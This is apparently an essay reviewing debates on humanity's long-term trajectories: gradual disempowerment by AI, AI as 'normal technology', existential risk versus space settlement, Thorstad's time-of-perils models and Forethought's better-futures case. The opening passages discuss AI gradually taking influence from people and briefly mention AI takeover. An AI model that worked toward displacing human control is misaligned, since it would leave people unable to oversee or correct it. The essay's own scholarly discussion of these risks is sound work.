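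Gradual disempowerment exposes a weakness in the trajectories paper's method. A graph of economic output would show a boom, and output could keep rising after people had lost all influence. The paper also calls for a written account alongside the numbers, but in this case only the written account would show that loss.

As *Why do we need social singularity?* points out, accounts of the gradual scenario assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. But AI depends on power grids, chip factories, investors and courts. If the loss of human influence damaged these, progress could stall before the loss became permanent.

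Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. For instance, AI may find promising drugs faster, while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They included electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies, and contrasted their view with visions of AI as something like a separate species.

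Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but they distrust most attempts to measure it because the tests use tasks with easily checked answers. AI does much better on these than on long, open-ended work. In their own first evaluations, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against full automation in 2026, but models are improving so quickly that it could soon be out of date, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

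They also want to remove some of the bottlenecks, for example by speeding up drug testing. This puts them in some tension with Kulveit and colleagues, since an institution that adopts AI faster may also stop needing people sooner. Each slow step probably has to be judged individually, since it could be either inertia or a safeguard.

### How far the co-authors disagree

The paper's statement that AI could solve problems or cause mass destruction was broad enough for all fourteen authors to endorse. Their later statements differ much more. In 2024 Yampolskiy told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he put the chance of AI destroying humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%.

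Robin Hanson argued in 2023 against a moratorium on AI development. He regards future AIs as descendants of humanity and expects their values to differ from ours much as those of distant biological descendants would. Olle Häggström has argued for pausing development of the most advanced systems. Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, is sceptical of the case that AI is likely to kill everyone. Torres also thinks extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would cause, so the absence of future generations would not make it worse.

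This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values, and new evidence can only help with the facts. Better forecasts might bring Yampolskiy and Torres closer on the probability of disaster, but they would not help Hanson and Häggström decide whether a flourishing civilization of machines would be a success or a loss.

### What would settle the factual dispute

The factual dispute is largely about how long AI will need people. If AI research soon stops needing them, an abrupt break becomes much more likely. If research still needs people but the rest of the economy gradually stops needing them, Kulveit and colleagues have the better forecast. If organisations continue to depend on human judgement at many slow steps, Kapoor and colleagues have the better forecast.

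For research, the most useful test would compare how long whole projects take with and without AI, given the same computing power. Counting AI-written code doesn't measure this, because it leaves out the slower steps. It would also be informative if the share of code changes that need human help fell sharply from 88%, particularly if independent experts began to accept open-ended research by AI agents.

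In the wider economy, the signs to watch are labour's share of income, the share of government revenue that comes from taxing work, and whether firms that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. A stable labour share after years of highly capable AI would be evidence against gradual disempowerment, and a steep fall would be evidence for it. But a fall would not prove that people had lost control, since they could still vote to redistribute the income. If electorates tried to do so and failed, that would be stronger evidence that they had lost control.

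## What the long-term future implies for present priorities

Baum and colleagues set out five rival answers to the question of what people today should put first if they care about the whole future. They test the answers under time-neutral total utilitarianism, their example of an ethical view, on which more welfare is better whenever it occurs. Each answer has a strong case:

- (A) Prevent human extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He judged the second many times worse, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.
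- (B) Prevent any permanent loss of advanced civilization. Suppose a nuclear war leaves a small population that never rises above subsistence. Greaves points out that total welfare over the whole future would then be massively lower, even though humanity had survived.
- (C) Hasten breakthroughs in technology and make sure they improve welfare. Better technology could help prevent later catastrophes and make space travel much cheaper, and it does the most good if it arrives before a catastrophe does.
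- (D) Hasten the settlement of space and make sure it improves welfare. Earth has limited room and will one day be uninhabitable, so the largest and longest-lasting civilizations would have to live elsewhere.
- (E) Improve welfare now. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save someone from dying of malaria. Nobody has comparable evidence for a way of helping people in a million years.

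"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" rejects E on the grounds that people can affect catastrophes, new technologies and the settlement of space. This answers only part of the case for E. The paper's first description of E also mentions the worry that nobody understands the long-term effects of present decisions well enough to be guided by them, but the paper doesn't return to it. Greaves gives an extreme example, in which helping someone across the road changes who is later born and so leads to a dictatorship a century later. Not helping could do the same, so the possibility gives no reason to act either way. The worry is weaker for actions against a known danger, such as securing a laboratory that holds deadly pathogens, because the direction of the effect is much clearer.

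*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* tentatively concludes that preventing extinction may not always be more important than preventing a very large disaster with survivors. Such a disaster could also change civilization's long-term course. The survivors might never recover industry, and even a successful recovery would probably delay the settlement of space.

### Settling space and the cost of delay

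Current space missions depend on Earth and would end with it. A few small self-sufficient colonies, on Mars or the moons Ganymede and Callisto, might outlast Earth but would continue civilization only on a small scale. Civilization could grow much larger if colonies expanded and founded new ones. "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" cites an estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, which would mean billions of possible destinations in this galaxy alone.

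If every colony founds others at a steady rate, civilization grows exponentially. If its size at time t is 2<sup>t</sup>, it doubles in each unit of time, and a catastrophe that delays it by n units reduces its size at time t to 2<sup>t−n</sup>. A delay of three doublings therefore leaves it at one eighth of the size it would otherwise have had at any given time. How much this matters in the long run depends on what stops the growth.

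Growth might stop at a fixed date, for example because the expansion of the universe had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach. The delayed civilization would then permanently be one eighth of the size it would have been without the delay. For a total utilitarian, that is about as bad as an 87.5% chance of extinction. Growth might instead stop at a fixed ceiling K, for example because people had settled every habitable planet. The delayed civilization would then reach the same ceiling n units of time later, and the total loss would be only about n × K. If civilization stayed at the ceiling for a million units of time, a delay of three units would reduce the total by about three millionths.

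Baum and colleagues think the older regions of a spacefaring civilization would probably reach a limit on their growth long before they became uninhabitable. Competition for resources, or even war between star systems, could then shrink the civilization. They expect civilization to end eventually, since the stars will stop shining in about 10<sup>14</sup> years.

They also give a geometric reason to expect slower growth. Suppose civilization already gets as much value as it can from each unit of volume, and spreads in all directions at a constant maximum speed c. After time t it fills at most a sphere of volume

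(4/3)π(ct)<sup>3</sup>.

Under cubic growth, doubling the time multiplies the size by eight, whereas exponential growth would eventually need more space than anyone could have reached. "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" doesn't work out what cubic growth implies for delay, but cubic growth weakens the paper's case. If growth stops at a fixed date T, a delay of d reduces the final size by a fraction of about 3d/T. With ten billion years of expansion, a delay of 100,000 years would reduce the final size by about 0.003%.

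### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the best-known argument that delay in settling space matters little, though it first presents the loss from delay as enormous. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion lives. With minds running on computers, the figure would be about 10<sup>29</sup>. A utilitarian might conclude from these figures that nothing matters more than faster technology.

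Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, setting civilization back by 100,000 years would be about as bad as raising existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

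This removes most of the support that B gets from delay, but it doesn't restore A, because a collapse without recovery is also an existential catastrophe. The case for B then depends on how often a collapse would be permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction this century is 1%, the chance of a collapse with survivors is 10%, and one collapse in five is permanent. The risk of permanent collapse would then be 2%, twice the risk of extinction. If only one collapse in a hundred were permanent, it would be 0.1%, a tenth of the risk of extinction.

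Bostrom's argument also weakens the "hasten" half of C and D, at least for total utilitarians. But he finds that speed could matter a great deal for those who give weight only to people who exist now or will exist anyway, because present people can benefit from the settlement of space only if new technology keeps them alive long enough to see it.

### How safe the future would have to be

Bostrom's comparison assumes that a civilization that gets through its present dangers could last for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad tests that assumption. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

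v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future has an expected value of four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that to five, a gain of only one century. The gain would be the same if the risk were 0.1% per century and the expected value were 999 centuries, because making this century safe does not reduce the risk in later centuries.

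A constant 20% risk per century would also undermine Bostrom's comparison. The chance of surviving even 10,000 years would be 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about one in five billion, so there would be almost no future to delay.

In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad allows for growth. If the value of each century grew cubically, as it might if civilization spread outward in a sphere, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk per century is 20%, and about 73,500 times as much if it is 2%. Cubic growth therefore strengthens the case for safety most when risk is already low. The growth also has to begin soon, and Thorstad doubts that people would keep setting out in every direction for many centuries.

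Background risk can matter for practical decisions too. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that reduced biological risk by 1%. In one of their three models, it cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the range rose to between $12,500 and $625,000. He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved. But with a background risk of 1%, the original range barely changed.

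Many people who think the present is very dangerous expect later centuries to be much safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself before it has learned to control that power. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, measured in present centuries of value:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
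|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Safety work can therefore be very valuable, but only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is tiny. Thorstad thinks the reasons for expecting this are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but uniting countries that each have at least a twentieth of the world's people would make them care at most twenty times as much about everyone's survival. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety and less on extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the main risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that real governments may not spend as wisely as those in the model.

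Space settlements would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could follow people to Mars. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but only after many millennia.

These replies show that a safe future is far from assured, but someone who gives it a modest probability could still value safety work highly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it never falls. The expected value of the same cut in risk is then about 16 centuries, 160 times its value if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for instance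 by giving control of civilization to a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large omission, because many people who expect a turning point this century expect AI to cause it.

Thorstad doesn't conclude that preventing catastrophe is worthless. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, not counting future lives. Some safety work would be a good use of money on that basis alone.

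### Whose values, and whose suffering

All these calculations treat more welfare as better, which many people would not accept. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. They object that on Bostrom's fuller definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. People who value virtue, freedom or equality may not find a lasting future without industry abhorrent.

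The objection applies mainly to B, C and D, since Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. They want researchers to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures, and they want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. For example, they criticise Ord for recommending research on safe advanced AI rather than recommending that AI be delayed or put under democratic control.

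Baum and colleagues can reply that a collapse would kill billions of people, which nearly everyone opposes. This is a good reason to prevent collapse, but it applies equally to a collapse from which civilization soon recovers. To argue that permanence makes a collapse far worse, they still need to explain what makes a future valuable. Their explanation need not be utilitarian, since people who care about equality or freedom could also object to permanent poverty or a lasting dictatorship.

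Suffering-focused views raise a different problem. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, begins with the ethics of imposing risks on others. It may be right to drive a little dangerously to get an injured person to hospital, but not to put pedestrians at the same risk just to increase someone else's pleasure. Knutsson suggests that creating happy people may similarly be a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

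His argument is strongest against D. Settling space on a large scale could create vast numbers of new beings, some of whom might live terrible lives, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that conditions in space might encourage oppression and violent conflict. The argument is weaker against preventing a pandemic or nuclear war, which would spare living people suffering and death and so is not a pure benefit. Knutsson himself favours preventing conflict and increasing people's moral concern for others. People who think happiness can outweigh suffering would still accept some risk for the sake of a large, happy population, and calculations about trajectories cannot settle that disagreement.

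### Making the future better or more likely

C and D combine hastening a change with making sure that it goes well. The second task became the subject of a wider debate when Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, invited participants to discuss whether additional work should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the future if intelligent life survives.

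In the symposium, MacAskill argued for improving the quality of the future, and Forethought, the research group where he works, developed the argument in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). The paper treats the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a share of the best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is eight times the 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 added by raising S by one point.

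The result depends on F being low, which is easiest to believe if value keeps rising in proportion to the number of happy people. In the symposium, MacAskill admitted that he finds this hard to accept. He compared a wonderful society that stays within the solar system for five billion years with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society twenty times as large. A total utilitarian should prefer the gamble, because its expected value is twice as high. If that seems wrong, a good future confined to the solar system may already be close to the best possible. Survival would then matter more than further improvement, and D would lose much of its appeal.

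Forethought concedes that if the case fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. Stockpiling protective equipment reduces the danger from pandemics even if only one country does it, but good rules for distant space settlements or the rights of digital minds would often need international agreement. MacAskill replied in the symposium that work on AI takeover had also seemed intractable a decade earlier.

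Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out that extinction is permanent, while improvements in values and institutions may wear off. MacAskill answered that some arrangements could become permanent this century, especially if AI enforced them or kept rulers alive indefinitely. He thought this was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. Participants' estimates of the extinction risk ranged from well under 1% to about 90%, partly because they differed on whether surviving AI systems would count as intelligent life.

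Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of how focusing only on existential risk could lead to a bad choice. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. The future's expected value would be 95% of its original value with the government and 99% without it, but someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would still choose the government.

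One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, replied that most permanent arrangements that predictably lower the future's value would leave it less than a tenth as good. Such arrangements would then count as existential catastrophes, and people trying to prevent those catastrophes would already have reason to oppose them. If the commenter is right, the two approaches would usually lead to the same work. The approaches would still differ on the world government, because a permanent loss of 5% is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.
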